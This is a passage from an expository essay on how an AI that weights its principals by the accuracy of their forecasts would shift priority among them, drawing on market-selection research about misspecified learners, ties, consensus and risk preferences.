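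A learner may take a while to get ahead. Someone who is certain that the chance of a wet spring is 0.59 is almost right from the first day, while open-minded Omar has to learn the chance from scratch. On average, the person with the fixed forecast stays ahead of him for about 23,000 springs. If the AI made one relevant observation a minute, it would make that many in 16 days.

Easley and colleagues estimate how long a slightly wrong Bayesian, with an error of size ε, keeps at least half of the wealth. Their upper limits grow like 1/ε² against a rival who knows the truth, 1/ε³ against a rival with logarithmic regret, and 1/ε⁴ against one whose regret grows like the square root of time. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 gives limits of around ten thousand, a million and a hundred million periods.

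They also simulated such a contest over a million periods, in which one outcome had a true chance of 0.7. The Bayesian considered 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Her rival chose among 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3 using UCB, a standard no-regret method that tries each option until it is confident which is best. They started with equal wealth. In the long run the rival held almost everything, but during the first 10,000 periods the Bayesian still had half of the wealth about half of the time. A rival who had known the true chance from the start would have been 99 to 1 ahead after about 160 periods, so experimenting with bad options greatly delayed the rival's lead.

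When both kinds of learner had the same list of models and the true model was on it, the Bayesian drove the other out. In another simulation, two Bayesians had lists of three and four models. Both lists included the true model, and each Bayesian started by giving every model on her list equal probability. Both survived, and the one with the shorter list kept the larger share of the wealth. She started with a probability of 1/3 on the true model and the other started with 1/4, which implies a split of about 57% to 43%. Two UCB learners with the same lists ended up roughly level, because their continuing experiments erased the early lead.

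Small errors in updating can also keep a Bayesian from learning the truth. Easley and colleagues study a learner with two candidate models, one of them true. At each step she is equally likely to give the new evidence slightly too much weight and her old beliefs slightly too little, or the reverse. She never settles on the true model, even though these errors average out to zero.

This is the gambler's problem from earlier. If the slips are 10%, her accumulated evidence is multiplied by 0.9 about as often as by 1.1, and 0.9 × 1.1 is 0.99. Typically, any piece of evidence loses half its weight after about 140 steps. She is always judging by the recent past, so she keeps losing a little, and her share of wealth goes to zero against anyone whose beliefs do converge. A person who revised her beliefs by feel would probably do worse. An AI that does the arithmetic for its principals removes the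 slips, but it can't add a model that people haven't considered.

### Two sturdier ways to learn

A Bayesian's confidence can become a handicap if the world changes. Suppose a principal thinks the chance of a wet spring is either 3/4 or 1/4. It is 3/4 for 200 years, then the climate shifts and it becomes 1/4. By then she is almost certain of 3/4, and the new evidence offsets the old only as fast as the old built up, so she needs about another 200 years to think the two equally likely.

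Easley and colleagues suggest a small correction. After the t-th update, the learner adds 1/t² to the probability of every model on her list, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. These additions shrink quickly enough that, in a stable world, the regret they add stays bounded with high probability, and she still survives against someone who knows the truth. They also keep every model's probability from falling much below 1/t², so the principal would need only about 20 springs to recover after the climate shifts. The learner's regret grows with the number of shifts times the logarithm of time, but only if each new climate is already on her list.

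Their other proposal deals with a list that doesn't include the truth. The learner bets as a Bayesian while tracking how a no-regret method would have done. If her bets fall too far behind that method, she switches to it permanently. To avoid switching because of bad luck, she lets the permitted gap grow slightly faster than the square root of time. If the truth is on the list, she almost certainly never switches and her expected regret stays bounded. If it isn't, her regret still grows more slowly than time.

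But the permitted gap is enormous in terms of wealth. In the simulation with the Bayesian who settled on 0.8, the paper's formula, with a minimum stake of a tenth on each outcome, would trigger the switch after roughly 560,000 of the million periods. By then the Bayesian would have almost nothing left to bet. The method limits regret, but it would not protect the weight of a principal who relied on it.

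Either of these methods forecasts each spring from all the springs before it. Together, those forecasts assign a probability to any whole history, so the AI could score a principal who used one of the methods in the same way as anyone else. Ruth could therefore submit the version with the small correction instead of a fixed list of climates. But the AI would also use its forecasts to decide what to plant in her orchard, so she should choose it only if she really thinks the climate may change.

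## What happens when nobody's model is correct?

If no principal has the right model, the weight goes to whoever is least wrong, and the AI eventually acts on a false belief. Two principals who are exactly equally wrong alternate in having nearly all the weight. They reach a lasting compromise only under special conditions, such as when each takes some account of what the other thinks.

This is probably the normal situation, since real people don't know the exact chance of a wet spring, as the farm's neighbour did. Economists call a forecaster misspecified if none of the models she considers is true. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) develops a general framework for people who keep making choices and updating their beliefs within such a set of models.

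### The least wrong belief wins

Suppose an AI has two new principals, Ida and Max, who are equally patient and start with equal weight. Ida always puts the chance of a wet spring at 0.4 and Max always puts it at 0.6. The true chance is 0.51. Max's relative entropy is 0.0166 and Ida's is 0.0247, so Max has the higher survival index and Ida's weight goes to zero over time.

A wet spring multiplies the ratio of Max's weight to Ida's by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a dry spring divides it by 1.5, so the ratio's natural logarithm rises or falls by 0.405. Wet springs are only slightly more common, so the average gain is 0.02 × 0.405, or 0.008 per spring, and Max needs about 570 springs on average to get 99 to 1 ahead. Luck matters much more than usual here. After 570 springs, the logarithm of the ratio has a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 9.7, so Ida still has nearly a one in three chance of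 being ahead. The mean reaches twice the standard deviation after about 10,000 springs.

If Ida and Max were traders with equal wealth and logarithmic utility, the price of a wet claim would become a worse forecast over time, as it did when Ruth drove out Omar. It would move from 0.5 to 0.6, and its relative entropy would rise from 0.0002 to 0.0166. Blume and Easley conclude that in the long run a market can be no better informed than its fittest trader. The AI would likewise end up serving Max and planning for his forecast of 0.6, and more rain data would not change that, because Max's belief is fixed.

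The model closest to the truth in relative entropy also may not lead to the best decisions. The thirsty wheat from earlier does better than the hardy kind if the chance of a wet year is above 0.625. Suppose the true chance is 0.65. Someone who believes 0.6 is much closer to the truth than someone who believes 0.8, but she plants the hardy seed and gets 7 tonnes a year, while the other plants the thirsty seed and averages 7.2. The weight goes to the first person, even though she harvests less. Massari and Newton (2020), in *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models*, make this point about a player who learns by Bayes' rule. She may not settle on the model that would earn her the most, so people who learn in other ways can displace a population of Bayesians.

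### Two people who are equally wrong

Now suppose the true chance is exactly 0.5, so Ida and Max are equally wrong. The logarithm of their weight ratio still moves by 0.405 each spring, but it is now equally likely to rise or fall. It therefore follows a random walk, like the running score in a game of coin tossing.

After 100 springs, a surplus of ten wet or ten dry ones puts one forecaster ahead by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The chance of a lead at least that large is 37%. The typical surplus grows with the square root of the number of springs, so even splits become rare.

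| Springs so far | Chance that one of them has over 99% of the weight |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

The lead keeps changing hands forever, but sometimes only after an enormous wait, as with Borel's Parisian coin tossers. Over a long period, there is about a 41% chance that the same person leads for more than nine tenths of the time. Beker and Espino give an example of an economy like this, where no trader considers the true model and all the traders have equal relative entropy with respect to the truth. The traders' likelihood ratio keeps swinging between values near zero and arbitrarily large ones, so they never stop changing their investments.

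A near tie between fixed beliefs is much more likely than an exact one, and it would take a long time to tell the two apart. If the true chance were 0.501, Max would need about a million springs before his advantage reliably outweighed luck. An AI that makes a few thousand relevant observations would shift its priorities between Ida and Max more or less as if they were tied.

Each of them leads half the time on average, but the AI would almost always act on 0.4 or 0.6 and hardly ever on the true value, 0.5, so this isn't a real compromise. It would also be bad for Ida and Max. Suppose Ida's share of the harvest is 99% in half of all years and 1% in the other half. If she has logarithmic utility, that is worth about as much to her as a steady 10%, because √(0.99 × 0.01) is about 0.1. Ida and Max both preferred this plan to an even split when they agreed to it, because each expected the other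 to be left with 1%.

### Ties among three or more people

When more traders tie, who gets a turn depends on how their beliefs are arranged. Blume and Easley describe each belief by its log-odds, the logarithms of the ratios between the probabilities it gives to the possible outcomes. A trader is extremal if her log-odds are not a weighted average of the other tied traders', and interior if the others' log-odds surround hers. A trader on the edge between others, but not at a corner, is a boundary trader. For every extremal trader, some run of luck favours her over all the others at once. No run of luck does this for an interior trader, because any run favours some other trader more.

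Suppose the true chance of a wet spring is 0.5 and Vera joins Ida and Max. Vera knows the true chance but is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.931 against their 0.95, which gives all three the same survival index. They have logarithmic utility and start with equal weights. When there have been as many wet springs as dry ones, each gets a third of the harvest. When there have been ten more wet springs than dry ones, Max gets 87% and Vera 11.5%, and with twenty more, Max gets 98% and Vera less than 2%. A surplus of dry springs favors Ida in the same way. Vera is what Blume and Easley call a negligible survivor, because she has a decent share only when the counts are nearly equal, which happens infinitely often but in a smaller and smaller fraction of years.

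Vera survives because a random walk along a line keeps returning to its starting point. With three kinds of weather, the record of luck has two independent directions, and a random walk on a plane also keeps returning. With four kinds, the record has three directions, and a random walk in three dimensions eventually moves away for good. Blume and Easley therefore state that an interior trader survives with two or three possible states and vanishes with four or more. Extremal traders always survive, and each holds nearly everything infinitely often.

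Blume and Easley's proof depends on how many directions the traders' beliefs differ in, so the number of states is probably not quite the right test. If there are four kinds of weather but everybody disagrees only about how often it rains, there is one direction and Vera survives. Surrounding someone in three dimensions takes at least four other people, so an AI with four principals or fewer can't lose one in this way. The draft, which they call "very incomplete", also claims that each extremal trader holds nearly everything for a definite positive fraction of the time, but in a random walk without drift that fraction never converges.

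Interior traders exist only if people differ in patience. Equally patient people who tie are all extremal, because equally wrong forecasts lie on a closed curve around the truth, and that curve bulges outwards everywhere. In Blume and Easley's illustration, three such traders face three possible states, and prices wander forever inside the triangle formed by their beliefs. If all three beliefs are on the same side of the truth, the triangle doesn't contain it, so even the long-run average price is wrong. If one trader's forecast improves even slightly, that trader ends up with all the wealth. If it gets slightly worse, that trader loses everything, and prices move back and forth between the other two beliefs.

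### Right at different times, or about different things

People can also tie because each of them is right some of the time. Suppose the chance of a wet spring alternates between 0.6 for a century and 0.4 for a century. Max is exactly right in the first century, and by the end of it he is typically ahead of Ida by about 3,300 to 1. Ida is exactly right in the second century, but she needs all of it to catch up, and then the chance returns to 0.6. Luck aside, Max has more weight throughout, even though each of them is right half the time.

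The rule also gives each person a single weight for everything the AI observes. Suppose Ruth forecasts the weather perfectly but loses 0.05 a year on wheat prices, and Omar forecasts prices perfectly but loses 0.03 a year on the weather. Omar's total loss is lower, so he gets 99 times Ruth's weight after about 230 years, and the AI then relies on his weather forecasts. Combining her weather forecasts with his price forecasts would have lost nothing, but the rule can't weight the parts of a person's model separately.

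The AI's own actions may also determine whose model predicts better. If Ruth's model is better for the orchard and Omar's is better for the wheat, then the more weight Ruth has, the more the AI works in the orchard, where her predictions are better, and her weight tends to grow further. Early luck could then determine who ends up with all the weight. If each model were better for the other person's crop, the weights would tend to return to the middle.

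### When people lean on the consensus

Averaging Ida's and Max's forecasts would have beaten both of them. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, by Pietro Dindo and Filippo Massari, describes when a market does this averaging by itself. In the paper's model, traders bet on a mixture of a fixed opinion and the market consensus, as Ruth and Omar did when they staked a fifth of the Kelly amount.

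The consensus can beat the best trader only if some mixture of the traders' fixed opinions would beat the best single opinion. This can't happen if everyone errs in the same direction or if somebody knows the truth. At least one trader must also base their forecast partly on the consensus. In the paper's main example, the true chance is 0.5 and the two traders' opinions are 0.4 and 0.7.

| Weight the 0.4 trader puts on own opinion | Weight the 0.7 trader puts on own opinion | Result |
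|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | The 0.4 trader ends up with everything |
| 20% | 90% | The 0.4 trader ends up with everything |
| 100% | 20% | Both survive, but prices are no more accurate than the 0.4 trader |
| 20% | 20% | Both survive, and prices are more accurate than either opinion |

In the last row, whoever gets too rich starts to lose, just as Ruth and Omar did. The two traders are equally accurate when the 0.4 trader has 71% of the wealth, which puts the consensus at 0.4875. Luck still moves the shares, but by a rough calculation the 0.4 trader's share is between 55% and 85% about two thirds of the time. With these fluctuations, the consensus loses about 0.0045 per observation on average, compared with 0.020 for the better opinion alone.

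If both traders put even less weight on their own opinions, the consensus gets closer to the truth. Dindo and Massari describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, since prices become accurate because people believe they are. But a consensus that starts out wrong takes longer to correct, because very little wealth moves between two traders who bet almost identically.

With logarithmic utility, as in this example, and a fixed total to share, traders can work out the consensus from prices alone. In general they would also need to know everybody's tastes and consumption, so the paper studies easier measures too. An AI only has to average its principals' forecasts using the priority weights it already keeps. This works because the paper weights each belief by one over the trader's marginal utility, which is proportional to the priority weight in a Pareto optimal plan with equally patient people.

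Two principals could therefore tell the AI to score each of them on a mix of 20% their own opinion and 80% the current average. Their weights would then fluctuate around 71% and 29%, and both would have a substantial say nearly all the time. Dindo and Massari prove that partly adopting this consensus never reduces a person's average accuracy in the long run, whatever the truth is. But it is hard to ask this of someone who is sure that her own model is right.

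### Compromise by accident

Traders can also rely on the consensus without meaning to. Bottazzi, Dindo and Giachini (2017), in *Long-run heterogeneity in an exchange economy with fixed-mix traders*, study traders who divide their money among long-lived assets, such as shares in an orchard, in proportion to the dividends they expect. These traders don't try to forecast resale prices.

Suppose one share pays out the harvest in wet years and another pays it out in dry years. Somebody who puts 80% of her money into the wet share is making a smaller bet on rain than it seems, because most of a share's value is its resale price, which she keeps whatever the weather. If everyone saves 95% of their wealth each year, only about a twentieth of her investment depends on the next year's weather. She is betting roughly as if her forecast were 5% her own opinion and 95% the market price.

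People with opposite errors can therefore coexist, as in Dindo and Massari's market. Bottazzi and colleagues find that this happens for a wide range of beliefs and still holds if the beliefs change slightly, so it isn't a coincidence like an exact tie. It happens because the traders don't hold the portfolios that would be best given their own beliefs, and this compensates for their mistakes. An AI that carries out a Pareto optimal plan gives each principal the bets that principal wants, so it wouldn't produce this kind of compromise by accident.

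### Learners with the wrong list

A person who considers several models is a bit like a small crowd. If none of the models is correct, she may do better by not settling on one. *Under-reaction* (Massari, 2025) compares a Bayesian with someone who has the same models but moves her probabilities only part of the way to those Bayes' rule gives.

Suppose, as before, that the models are 0.4 and 0.7 and the true chance is 0.5. The Bayesian becomes certain of 0.4. A learner who moves only a fifth of the way to the Bayesian update each time never becomes certain of either model, so she keeps forecasting something in between, usually near 0.5, and ends up with all the wealth. When she is nearly certain of 0.4, a wet spring multiplies the small probability she gives to 0.7 by about 1.15, and a dry one multiplies it by about 0.9. One wet and one dry spring together multiply it by 1.035, so it tends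 to grow back. For the Bayesian, the multipliers are 1.75 and 0.5, which together make 0.875, so the probability tends to shrink. If the slow learner moved two thirds of the way or more each time, she would settle on 0.4 too.

Moving slowly also carries limited risk. Massari proves that the slow learner's wealth relative to the Bayesian's never falls below a fixed fraction of its starting value. With two equally likely models and steps of a fifth, that fraction is at least (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. If the missing truth lies between the models and her steps are small enough, her advantage grows without limit. If the true chance were 0.41, steps of a fifth would be too large, and she would settle on 0.4 like the Bayesian. In either case, she could eventually do better still by treating every chance between 0 and 1 as possible. But a Bayesian who is certain that one of her two models is right has no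 reason to add others, and some models, such as two different kinds of forecasting software, have no obvious range in between.

But slow learning doesn't always win. In *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023) simulate four learners who consider only the chances 0.3 and 0.8. The first is a Bayesian and the second is a slow learner. The third averages the slow learner's recent forecasts, and the fourth starts afresh each time, using only the latest observation. Here are the results in terms of springs.

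| True chance of a wet spring | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | The averager ends up with everything |
| 0.25 | Everyone survives except the learner who uses only the latest spring |
| 0.15 after a wet spring, 0.75 after a dry one | The averager ends up with everything |
| 0.75 after a wet spring, 0.15 after a dry one | The learner who uses only the latest spring ends up with everything |

The forgetful learner wins in the last row because she forecasts about 0.66 after a wet spring and 0.41 after a dry one. These forecasts aren't very accurate, but they shift in the right direction, and the other learners smooth out the shift. Bottazzi and colleagues conclude that learning methods have no general ranking when everybody's models are wrong.

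A principal who doesn't know how her models are wrong therefore can't know which method to submit to the AI. But the paper describes a safe choice, which is to average the probabilities that the other people give to each whole history. Somebody who gives equal weight to three others will always give a history at least a third of the probability that the most successful of them gave it. A trader could hardly find out everyone else's beliefs, but the AI already has them. The principal would also have to be willing to let the AI use that average when it plans for her.

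### Luck in a very large group

With enough people, somebody will be right by luck. Massari, in his work on large economies, calls a trader skilled if the probability she gives to events is certain to keep pace with the true probability. A lucky trader is unskilled, but her forecasts happen to keep pace anyway. In a market with finitely many traders, an unskilled trader has no chance of staying lucky forever. But suppose a coin is about to be tossed ten times and each of 1,024 people is certain of a different sequence. One of them will be exactly right, and will have given the actual sequence 1,024 times as much probability as someone who knew the coin was fair.

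Massari's main example uses an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Insiders can see into the urn, so they always know the odds. Each outsider believes the chance of red is fixed, and the outsiders' beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. All the outsiders are wrong, since the odds keep changing, but the average of their probabilities for any sequence of draws equals the insiders' probability. For two reds in a row, the insiders' probability is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. An outsider who believes the chance of red is x gives two reds a probability of x², and the average of x² over all the outsiders is also 1/3.

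If everybody's coefficient of risk aversion is below 1, the outsiders end up with everything because, like Dina, they save more when they think they have found good bets. With a coefficient of 1/2, the insiders' consumption relative to the outsiders' falls roughly in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of draws, so it falls by a factor of about 100 over 10,000 draws. The outsiders who win are those whose belief happens to match the long-run proportion of red draws, which nobody could have known at the start. Prices still become accurate, even though the people with accurate beliefs lose everything.

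The full result needs infinitely many different beliefs, so it doesn't apply to an AI with a few principals. But an AI that served a million people would probably, at least early on, give some of its largest weights to people who had only been lucky. How much this matters depends on how elaborate their beliefs are. If a fair coin lands heads 55 times in 100, someone who always said 0.55 leads someone who always said 0.5 by only 1.65 to 1. Among a million people with detailed theories about when heads will come up, the luckiest could be far ahead of everyone who knew the coin was fair.

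## When do attitudes to risk decide who survives?

Attitudes to risk don't affect who survives when the total to be shared stays within fixed limits and people have ordinary preferences, though they do affect how much the loser gets along the way. If the total keeps growing, or if people treat risk in less standard ways, attitudes to risk can also decide who survives.

### From weights to shares

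Risk aversion changes how the AI turns priority weights into crates of apples, but not the weights themselves. Suppose the neighbour's weight is 100 times Ruth's, and both have the same risk aversion coefficient γ. The neighbour then consumes 100^(1/γ) times as much as Ruth, because the weight ratio is raised to the power 1/γ, as the likelihood ratio was earlier.

| Risk aversion coefficient of both | Neighbour's crates for each of Ruth's | Ruth's share |
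|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 3 | 4.6 | 18% |

With a coefficient of 3, an extra crate is worth so much to someone who has few that the AI keeps giving Ruth a decent share. The weight ratio has to reach about 970,000 before the neighbour gets 99 crates for each of hers. If the two have different coefficients, Ruth's determines how fast her consumption eventually falls. Once the neighbour has nearly everything, the neighbour's marginal utility barely changes, so Ruth's consumption falls by an average of 0.020/γ a spring, where γ is her coefficient.

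Caution can also stop people from betting. Alice and Bob wanted to bet on the colour of their cake when each valued half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Suppose they value half a cake at 28 instead, so the second half adds only 2. The bet is still worth 27 to each of them, but sharing is now worth 28, so they share. The robot also chooses sharing when it uses the weights. After a red cake, Alice's weight is 0.45 and Bob's is 0.05, so giving Alice the whole cake scores 13.5 and cutting it in half scores 14. The robot would give her the whole cake only if her weight were more than 14 times Bob's, which would require each of them to be more than 93.3% sure of their colour.

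The weights have still moved to 9 to 1. If the robot has a second cake to divide and that one is also red, the ratio becomes 81 to 1 and Alice gets all of it, so caution has only delayed the bet. Both like this plan beforehand, since each expects about 29.3 from the second cake instead of 28.

It also matters that the robot can only cut the cake in half. The values 0, 28 and 30 fit a risk aversion coefficient of about 0.9. If the robot could cut anywhere, it would give Alice about 92% of a red cake and Bob about 92% of a green one, and each would expect a value of 29.1. People who disagree about the odds nearly always want to make some bet, and risk aversion makes the bet smaller.

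### When the total keeps growing

The proof that attitudes to risk don't affect who survives assumes a limit on total output, so it doesn't apply to an economy that grows forever. Yan showed that in such an economy, only investors with the best score on an index combining accuracy, patience and risk aversion survive.

We can get the index from the same equation as before. For everyone who shares the harvest,

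w × βᵗ × P × 1/c^γ

must be equal. Take logarithms and divide by the number of years, and each person's average is ln β, minus relative entropy, minus γ times the growth rate of their own consumption. Call the average log growth of the whole economy G. Two people can both keep a share in the long run only if both their consumptions grow at the rate G, so the following number would have to be the same for both:

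ln β − relative entropy − γ × G

If one person's number is lower, their consumption has to grow more slowly than the economy's, and they vanish. (In Yan's version the signs are reversed, so the lowest index wins.)

In the earlier example, growth averages 2% a year with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and an investor who expects 2.5% has a relative entropy of 0.014 a year. Everyone is equally patient, so the table leaves out ln β.

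| Investor | Expected growth | γ | Relative entropy | γ × G | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2% | 3 | 0 | 0.060 | −0.060 |
| Optimist, equally cautious | 2.5% | 3 | 0.014 | 0.060 | −0.074 |
| Optimist, bolder | 2.5% | 2 | 0.014 | 0.040 | −0.054 |

The accurate investor beats the first optimist but loses to the second. The outcomes differ mainly because the investors save at different rates, not because of bold bets. Someone with a high coefficient of risk aversion gets little out of extra consumption once she is rich. If she expects the economy to grow, she prefers to consume more now and less later, so she saves less. In a shrinking economy, the more risk-averse person would have the advantage.

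The accurate investor's share of consumption shrinks toward zero even though his priority weight keeps rising relative to that of the bolder optimist. Suppose the two start with equal consumption. After a typical thousand years, the accurate investor's relative weight has grown about a millionfold, yet he gets only about a tenth of total consumption. The optimist gets the rest because he still benefits from extra consumption at that level, while the accurate investor would hardly benefit. Once the optimist has nearly everything, the accurate investor's share halves about every 340 years.

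An AI's principals could easily differ in caution, and the resources it manages could easily grow for a while. But growth of 2% a year can't last forever, since after a thousand years the total would be nearly 500 million times as large. The growth term also depends on time rather than on the number of observations. A difference of 1 in risk aversion gives the bolder principal an advantage of 0.02 a year however busy the AI is, whereas Ruth's error puts her at a disadvantage of 0.020 for every relevant observation. If the AI made one such observation a day, the disadvantage from her error would be 365 times the advantage she could get from her boldness. Differences in caution could therefore decide the outcome only if the AI rarely observes anything that the principals disagree about.

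### People who differ only in beliefs

In Yan's economy the accurate investor lost because he was more cautious than his rival. In *Market Selection* (2017), Kogan, Ross and colleagues studied how general the hypothesis is when preferences can take almost any form. They found that it holds if the economy's total endowment is bounded, or if relative risk aversion stays below some limit however rich or poor people are, but that it can't be extended much beyond those cases.

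If the coefficient rises with wealth and the economy grows, inaccurate people can survive even if everyone has the same preferences. Suppose marginal utility falls by a constant percentage with each extra crate, so that the coefficient is proportional to consumption, and suppose it equals 5 at 50 crates. The equation then fixes the difference between two people's consumption instead of the ratio. In a typical spring, the neighbour gains about 0.2 crates on Ruth.

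| Typical springs | Ruth's share of a fixed harvest of 100 crates | Ruth's share if the harvest starts at 100 and grows 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 500 | 0 | 50% |

If the harvest is fixed, the neighbour's lead eventually takes up all of it, but if the harvest grows, the lead becomes a tiny fraction of the total and Ruth survives without ever learning anything. A risk-aversion coefficient that rises forever is an extreme assumption, but a principal whose wants are nearly satisfied behaves much as if they had one. If an AI made its principals very rich, their weights might therefore matter less and less to what each of them got.

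### Influence without wealth

In a 2006 paper, the same four economists studied investors who consume only at a final date. They found that investors with wrong beliefs can keep affecting prices after their wealth has become negligible, so survival and influence on prices are separate questions.

We can see how this is possible on the farm. Suppose a wet spring raises the harvest by 10% and a dry one lowers it by 10%, the true chance of a wet spring is 0.6, and everyone has a coefficient of 3. Ida, who always puts the chance at 0.4, has lost so many bets that her weight is a millionth of the neighbour's and she consumes 1% as much. Most of today's value of a crate guaranteed for delivery 120 springs from now comes from futures in which dry springs have been common and apples are scarce. In those futures Ida's forecasts have done better than the neighbour's, so she owns most of the farm. As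 a result, the crate costs more than twice what it would without her.

The AI sets no prices, but it has to make the same valuation when it decides how much to store against a long drought. Under the rule, it multiplies Ida's tiny weight by the utility she expects, and she expects that drought and would suffer badly in it. Her weight might therefore have a large effect on the size of the store even if it barely affects this year's division.

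### People who get used to a standard of living

A person's caution may also depend on what she is used to. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, studied people who judge their consumption against a standard of living that follows the economy's past output. Each person has a habit strength, a number that measures how much this standard affects them.

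In a growing economy a single investor survives, as in Yan's, and if people are otherwise alike it is the one with the lowest effective risk aversion. We can work out the effective coefficient from Muraviev's utility function:

γ − habit strength × (γ − 1)

If γ is 3 and the habit strength is 0.6, the effective coefficient is 1.8. With growth of 2% a year, that is enough to offset Ruth's relative entropy of 0.020 a year when she competes with an accurate person who has the same γ and no habit. Ruth saves more because she knows she will be used to consuming more later. If γ is below 1, the effect reverses, and the person with the weakest habit survives.

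In Muraviev's model, investors also learn about growth from a public signal, and they may misjudge how informative it is. If they all overrate the signal or all underrate it, the investor with the most accurate estimate survives. If some overrate it and others underrate it, an investor who wrongly believes the signal is pure noise may survive while one who greatly overrates it is eliminated.

Principals can realistically have habits, but habits change who survives only because the economy grows. If the economy's size were bounded, the standard of living would be too, and accuracy would decide who survives, as before.

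### When risk and waiting come apart

In the ordinary expected utility formula, the coefficient γ measures both how much a person dislikes gambles and how much she dislikes having more in some years than in others. There is no obvious reason why these should go together. Somebody might refuse any gamble and yet happily live on very little now to have more in ten years. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed preferences that separate the two, and many models of asset prices now use them. In these preferences γ measures only the dislike of gambles, and a second number, ρ, measures the dislike of uneven consumption over time. The lower ρ is, the more a person saves when she expects a high return. Ordinary expected utility is the case in which γ and ρ are equal.

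Borovička (2020) showed in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* that with such preferences inaccurate people can survive alongside accurate ones, or even end up with all the wealth. Suppose the harvest never varies and the neighbour owns nearly all of it, so a wet claim costs about 0.6 before discounting. Ruth has a small stake and a γ of 2. The table gives the growth of her consumption relative to the neighbour's for three values of ρ.

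| Ruth's ρ | Growth from bets | Growth from saving more or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ordinary expected utility) | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.010 |
| 1 | −0.005 | 0 | −0.005 |
| 0.5 | −0.005 | +0.010 | +0.005 |

Ruth's bets lose the same amount in every row, because γ alone decides how she bets. She thinks a wet claim is overpriced at 0.6, so she expects a good return on her wealth from selling it. If ρ is 2, she spends some of the expected gain now. If ρ is 0.5, she saves more to take advantage of the expected return, and the extra saving more than covers her losses. In that case, with a discount factor of 0.95, she saves about 96% of her wealth while the neighbour saves 95%.

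If the positions were reversed and Ruth owned nearly everything, the neighbour would see a bargain too, and would gain from both betting and saving. So whoever is poor recovers, and neither of them vanishes. Omar's much larger error costs him 0.028 a spring in bets, but it also makes him expect much better returns, and with a ρ of 0.5 he would recover faster than Ruth. (He would be saving 99.8% of his wealth, which is hard to imagine anyone doing.)

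In a 2013 draft of the same paper, Borovička points out that this doesn't depend on growth. Even with a constant total, someone whose beliefs are arbitrarily wrong can coexist forever with someone who knows the truth. According to *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a QuantEcon online lecture on Borovička's model, this happens when ρ is below γ/(1 + γ), which is 2/3 when γ is 2.

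Optimism has another advantage when the total is risky. People have to be paid to hold a risky asset, and an optimist earns more of that payment because she holds more of the asset. The lecture computes who survives for values of γ up to 6 and ρ up to 2, assuming the other person is exactly right about growth.

| Error about yearly growth | Both survive | Inaccurate person takes all | Accurate person takes all | Luck decides which one takes all |
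|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points too high | 44% | 17% | 32% | 7% |
| 0.4 points too high | 49% | 1% | 44% | 7% |
| 0.5 points too low | 17% | 0% | 76% | 8% |

These percentages are shares of the combinations tried in the lecture, and they don't measure how common each combination is among real people. Both people can survive only if γ is greater than ρ, and luck can decide who survives only if γ is less than ρ. If people are close to indifferent to risk, whoever loses early makes increasingly risky bets and does not survive. If they are extremely cautious, the more optimistic person wins even when her beliefs are less accurate.

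### Optimism that cancels caution

Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, obtains similar results by asking which beliefs and discount factor would lead somebody with logarithmic utility to make the same choices as a given person, whatever that person's preferences. Dindo calls these the person's effective beliefs and effective discount factor. The survival index then works as before, with the effective values in place of the real ones. For the preferences in Dindo's examples, a person's effective belief is a blend of her own belief and the market price, and the more cautious she is, the closer it lies to the price.

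In one example, the economy either doubles or stays the same each period, with equal chances. Everyone has a γ of 2 and a ρ of 1, so everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth and only their bets matter. An accurate trader knows the odds, while an optimist believes the chance of doubling is 0.7 or, in a second version, 0.8. The best split for long-run growth puts 50% on each outcome.

| Optimist's belief | Who owns nearly everything | Price of a claim on doubling | Accurate trader's split | Optimist's split |
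|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Accurate trader | 0.20 | 33% | 43% |
| 0.7 | Optimist | 0.37 | 43% | 54% |
| 0.8 | Accurate trader | 0.20 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.8 | Optimist | 0.50 | 50% | 67% |

A claim on doubling is cheap because everybody wants insurance for the years without growth. The accurate trader is too cautious to buy as many of these claims as would maximise her growth. The optimist is just as cautious, but she overestimates the chance of doubling, which leads her to buy more. If she puts that chance at 0.7, her split between the two claims is closer to the growth-maximising 50% whoever sets the price, so the accurate trader's share of wealth shrinks to zero. If she puts it at 0.8, each trader does better when the other is rich, so both survive.

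Earlier, Jonas overtook Farah in the same way, but only at a price fixed from outside. Dindo's optimist wins at prices that she and her rival set together. She needs the total to vary. If it were constant and the accurate trader owned nearly everything, the price would equal the true chance, and he would have the perfect split.

Dindo also gives an example in which both traders have a γ of only 0.3 and one of them is a pessimist. Both bet too much, and each does worse when the other is rich, so early luck decides who ends up with all the wealth.

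If we set ρ equal to γ in any of these examples, the accurate trader wins again. In the first example, her bets are still worse than the optimist's, but her higher saving outweighs this. The two effects match exactly because the sum that scales a trader's effective beliefs so that they add up to one also enters her saving. Dindo points out that a slight change in one trader's ρ breaks the match.

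Borovička's and Dindo's results drop the assumption that a person's utility is an ordinary expected utility that adds up over time. It is hard to say whether principals meet that assumption. Borovička argues that the preference parameters that let both people survive are the ones economists commonly use to explain asset prices, but parameters that fit asset prices needn't describe any actual person.

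Critch's rule doesn't cover principals whose γ differs from their ρ. It needs a utility for every possible history, and these people also care about when they find out which history they are in. If γ is above ρ, they would rather know early, even if they could do nothing with the news. In Borovička's model, a planner can still carry out a Pareto optimal plan for two such people, but the weights then depend on more than the likelihood ratio, because the planner has to discount each person's future at a rate that changes with how much they have. An inaccurate person survives if, as she becomes poor, her patience grows enough relative to the other's to more than offset the effect of her relative entropy.

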